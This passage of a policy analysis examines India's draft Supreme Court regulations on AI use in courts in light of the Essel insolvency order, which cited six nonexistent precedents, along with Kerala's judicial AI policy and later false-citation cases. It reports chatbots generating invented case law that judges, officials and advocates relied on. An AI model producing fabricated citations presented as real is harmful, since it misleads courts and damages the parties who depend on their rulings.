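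The draft also does not cite the constitutional or statutory power behind it. That omission could matter for a tribunal whose procedure Parliament and the Ministry of Corporate Affairs otherwise control, especially because any inconsistent law would override the draft.

It is not clear whether any court has yet brought the regulations into force.

### What the draft requires

| Regulation | Requirement | Likely effect on the August 2024 order |
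|---|---|---|
| 8(3) | Take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it; the responsible officer may waive this for written reasons | Would expose the invented decisions if someone followed it |
| 19(1)(d) | Get written approval before using AI for legal research, precedent retrieval or citation checks | Would exclude an unapproved chatbot, though a tribunal could hardly detect one on a private phone |
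| 3(y) | Disclose generative AI content filed in court and have it verified centrally | None, unless the passages came from a party |
| 39 | Record AI incidents, their causes and the remedies | Could not prevent the first error, but would help explain it |
| 43 | Tell the parties when the court uses AI, and declare that use in a set form | Would give Essel a reason to check the citations |
| 44 | Create an authority for verification standards and tools | Depends on whether it checks draft orders as well as filings |

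The duty to verify is the rule most directly relevant to the Essel errors, but it has two weaknesses. "Reasonable care" might mean confirming that a case exists or opening the judgment to find the quoted words, and only the second would expose all six citations. The officer who used the tool can also skip the check by recording reasons. Perhaps the drafters had harmless uses in mind, such as correcting grammar, but there is no good reason to waive the check for a precedent that will appear in a judicial order, and the final version should not allow it.

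A duty to verify also depends on the diligence of the same person who might take a shortcut. Advocates already have that duty, and some still file invented cases. On its own, the rule probably would not have prevented the 2024 errors.

Disclosure helps because it involves people with a motive to find mistakes, as Essel's lawyers would have had in 2024. The draft requires courts to inform the parties "in a timely and accessible manner", but does not require them to do so before the decision or to share what the tool found. A notice that arrived with the order would have come too late to keep Essel out of insolvency, but it could still have led Essel's side to raise the false citations in its September 2024 appeal, about a year and a half before they came up in the Supreme Court.

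The duty on courts is also less clear than the duty on parties. It first refers to AI that assists with case management, document analysis or judicial administration, which might seem to leave out legal research. The next paragraph extends the duty to every permitted use of AI, including legal research. Judges would find the rule easier to follow if it named precedents.

The draft requires parties to submit a signed declaration with any document they prepared using AI. The court can ask which system they used and how they checked its output. Whoever submits false material bears full responsibility and cannot blame the software.

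Under the draft, judges and officials also remain accountable for decisions they make with AI, and hallucination is no excuse. But the draft mostly leaves open whom they answer to and what the consequences are. When someone breaks one of the absolute prohibitions, the AI committee must order remedial measures, and the draft's example is suspending the AI system. Suspension makes sense for a faulty transcription program but does little about a person who pastes a public chatbot's answer into an order.

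One of those prohibitions might have helped Essel. It bars any undisclosed AI system from court work that may materially affect a party's rights, and a party harmed by a breach can apply to the same court for a remedy. The ban would arguably cover an undisclosed chatbot used to find the six precedents. But Essel would first have had to discover that someone had used one, and the draft gives parties no express right to ask.

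### The case for caution

The draft is meant to encourage AI as well as control it. It contains a presumption in favour of responsible adoption and requires any authority that refuses or restricts an AI tool to record its reasons. Another regulation is headed "Innovation over Restraint".

The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, which represents the lawyers entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court, urged caution about using AI in the judicial system. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reported its submission on 18 July, about two weeks after the Essel judgment. A cautious lawyer could easily object to the presumption, because it requires a court to justify waiting.

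However, the Essel case is not a strong argument for banning AI from courts altogether. A ban would not have stopped someone from consulting a chatbot privately, and would have made that person less willing to admit it. An approved research tool that searched real judgments would have carried much less risk. Yadav reports that at the May hearing in the Vijayawada case, the judges suggested India should move towards a sovereign database and its own AI model. These would make research safer, but the NCLT could have looked up six Supreme Court judgments without them.

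### Kerala's policy and the tribunals' own rules

A High Court can regulate its judges' use of AI without waiting for national regulations, as Kerala's did in July 2025. Its policy covers the state's district judges and their staff, including interns and law clerks. They may use only approved AI tools, and may not use AI to arrive at findings, relief, orders or judgments. They must carefully verify any citations the tools produce. Courts must record each use, including the tool and the method of verification, and anyone who breaks the rules may face disciplinary action.

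Kerala's policy is stricter than the national draft in the ways most relevant to this case. It does not allow anyone to waive the check on a citation, and it links breaches to an existing disciplinary system, which a High Court can do because it controls the district judges. The record of AI use would also have answered most of the remaining questions about the Essel order, if people had filled it in honestly.

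The policy would not have applied to the NCLT, even to its bench in Kochi, because the tribunal is not part of the district judiciary. It also came eleven months after the first Essel order. A similar rule in Mumbai in August 2024 would have been more likely to prevent the errors than a general warning, because the policy covers assistants as well as judges and requires them to write down what they checked. Someone who has to record, for each case, that they opened the judgment and found the quotation is more likely to do it, or at least to notice when they haven't.

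Demir reports that California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that deal with hallucinated output. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

It is unclear whether the NCLT, the NCLAT or the Ministry of Corporate Affairs has issued its own AI instructions, as an internal circular may exist without being public. The draft regulations would let the head of a tribunal issue directions to put the national rules into effect. The NCLT's president could tell members and staff to open every judgment they cite without waiting for those regulations. If the bench had followed such an instruction in August 2024, it would have found all six errors.

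### False precedents since the ruling

False precedents continued to appear after July 2026, although some of the cases that reached the news were older. The customs order against Quanta Logistics came in August, and the Madhya Pradesh government cited a nonexistent Supreme Court judgment in November. The compilation that the Supreme Court criticised on 15 October is harder to date. Thyagarajan confirms that it was in Deepak Raheja's appeal, where the other side had complained in November 2025 about a rejoinder full of invented cases. The Court may have been describing that episode or a related one, so its remarks are not evidence of a new filing after the Essel judgment.

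The October ruling shows how uncertain the consequences can be, even when a party is plainly responsible for the filing. The respondents argued that the appellants had forfeited the right to a hearing on the merits. The judges heard the appeals anyway and dismissed them, which let insolvency proceedings continue against the companies that run the JW Marriott in Bengaluru and the Crowne Plaza in Pune.

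The judges had planned to impose exemplary costs but dropped them after learning that Raheja had died. They did not identify which judgments were false or find that AI had produced them. Thyagarajan mentions no penalty for the advocate.

On 21 November, Justice Prasanna B. Varale of the Supreme Court also warned more than 3,000 advocates in Mumbai, and 325 bar associations by video, never to rely blindly on chatbots or submit misleading AI-generated filings. Joshi reports in *Never rely blindly on chatbots or submit misleading AI-generated filings* that the judge was also worried about a digital divide for lawyers in taluka courts, which serve small towns and rural areas. Those lawyers may have free chatbots but no subscription to a legal database, so a duty to verify will be a heavier burden on them than on a large firm in Mumbai.

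The checks leave a larger gap for tax and customs officers. These officers wrote three of the orders that courts quashed over false precedents between July and November, and the Surat customs penalty alone was nearly five times the bank's claim against Essel. The BCI does not regulate them. The draft regulations cover tribunals and statutory commissions, and an officer who decides tax or customs disputes within a government department does not clearly belong to either group. The main deterrent for these officers is still the Essel rule.

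The number of known cases worldwide is rising quickly. Of the 2,203 court matters in the public tracker that Demir cited in October, 1,264 date from 2026. That is between four and five a day, up from two or three a day in Damien Charlotin's count at the end of 2025. His count may come from the same database. The recorded cases include judges' own orders, but Demir does not say how many.

These figures are a poor measure of how often false precedents reach courts. A case is counted only if someone notices the problem, a court mentions it and someone adds the case to the list, so closer checking alone can raise the total. One case may involve a single wrong citation or more than a hundred. Calculating a rate would also require the number of filings and orders that people checked. The count also omits errors that nobody has found yet. The Essel citations would have been missing from any such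 list for about twenty months after the NCLT published them.
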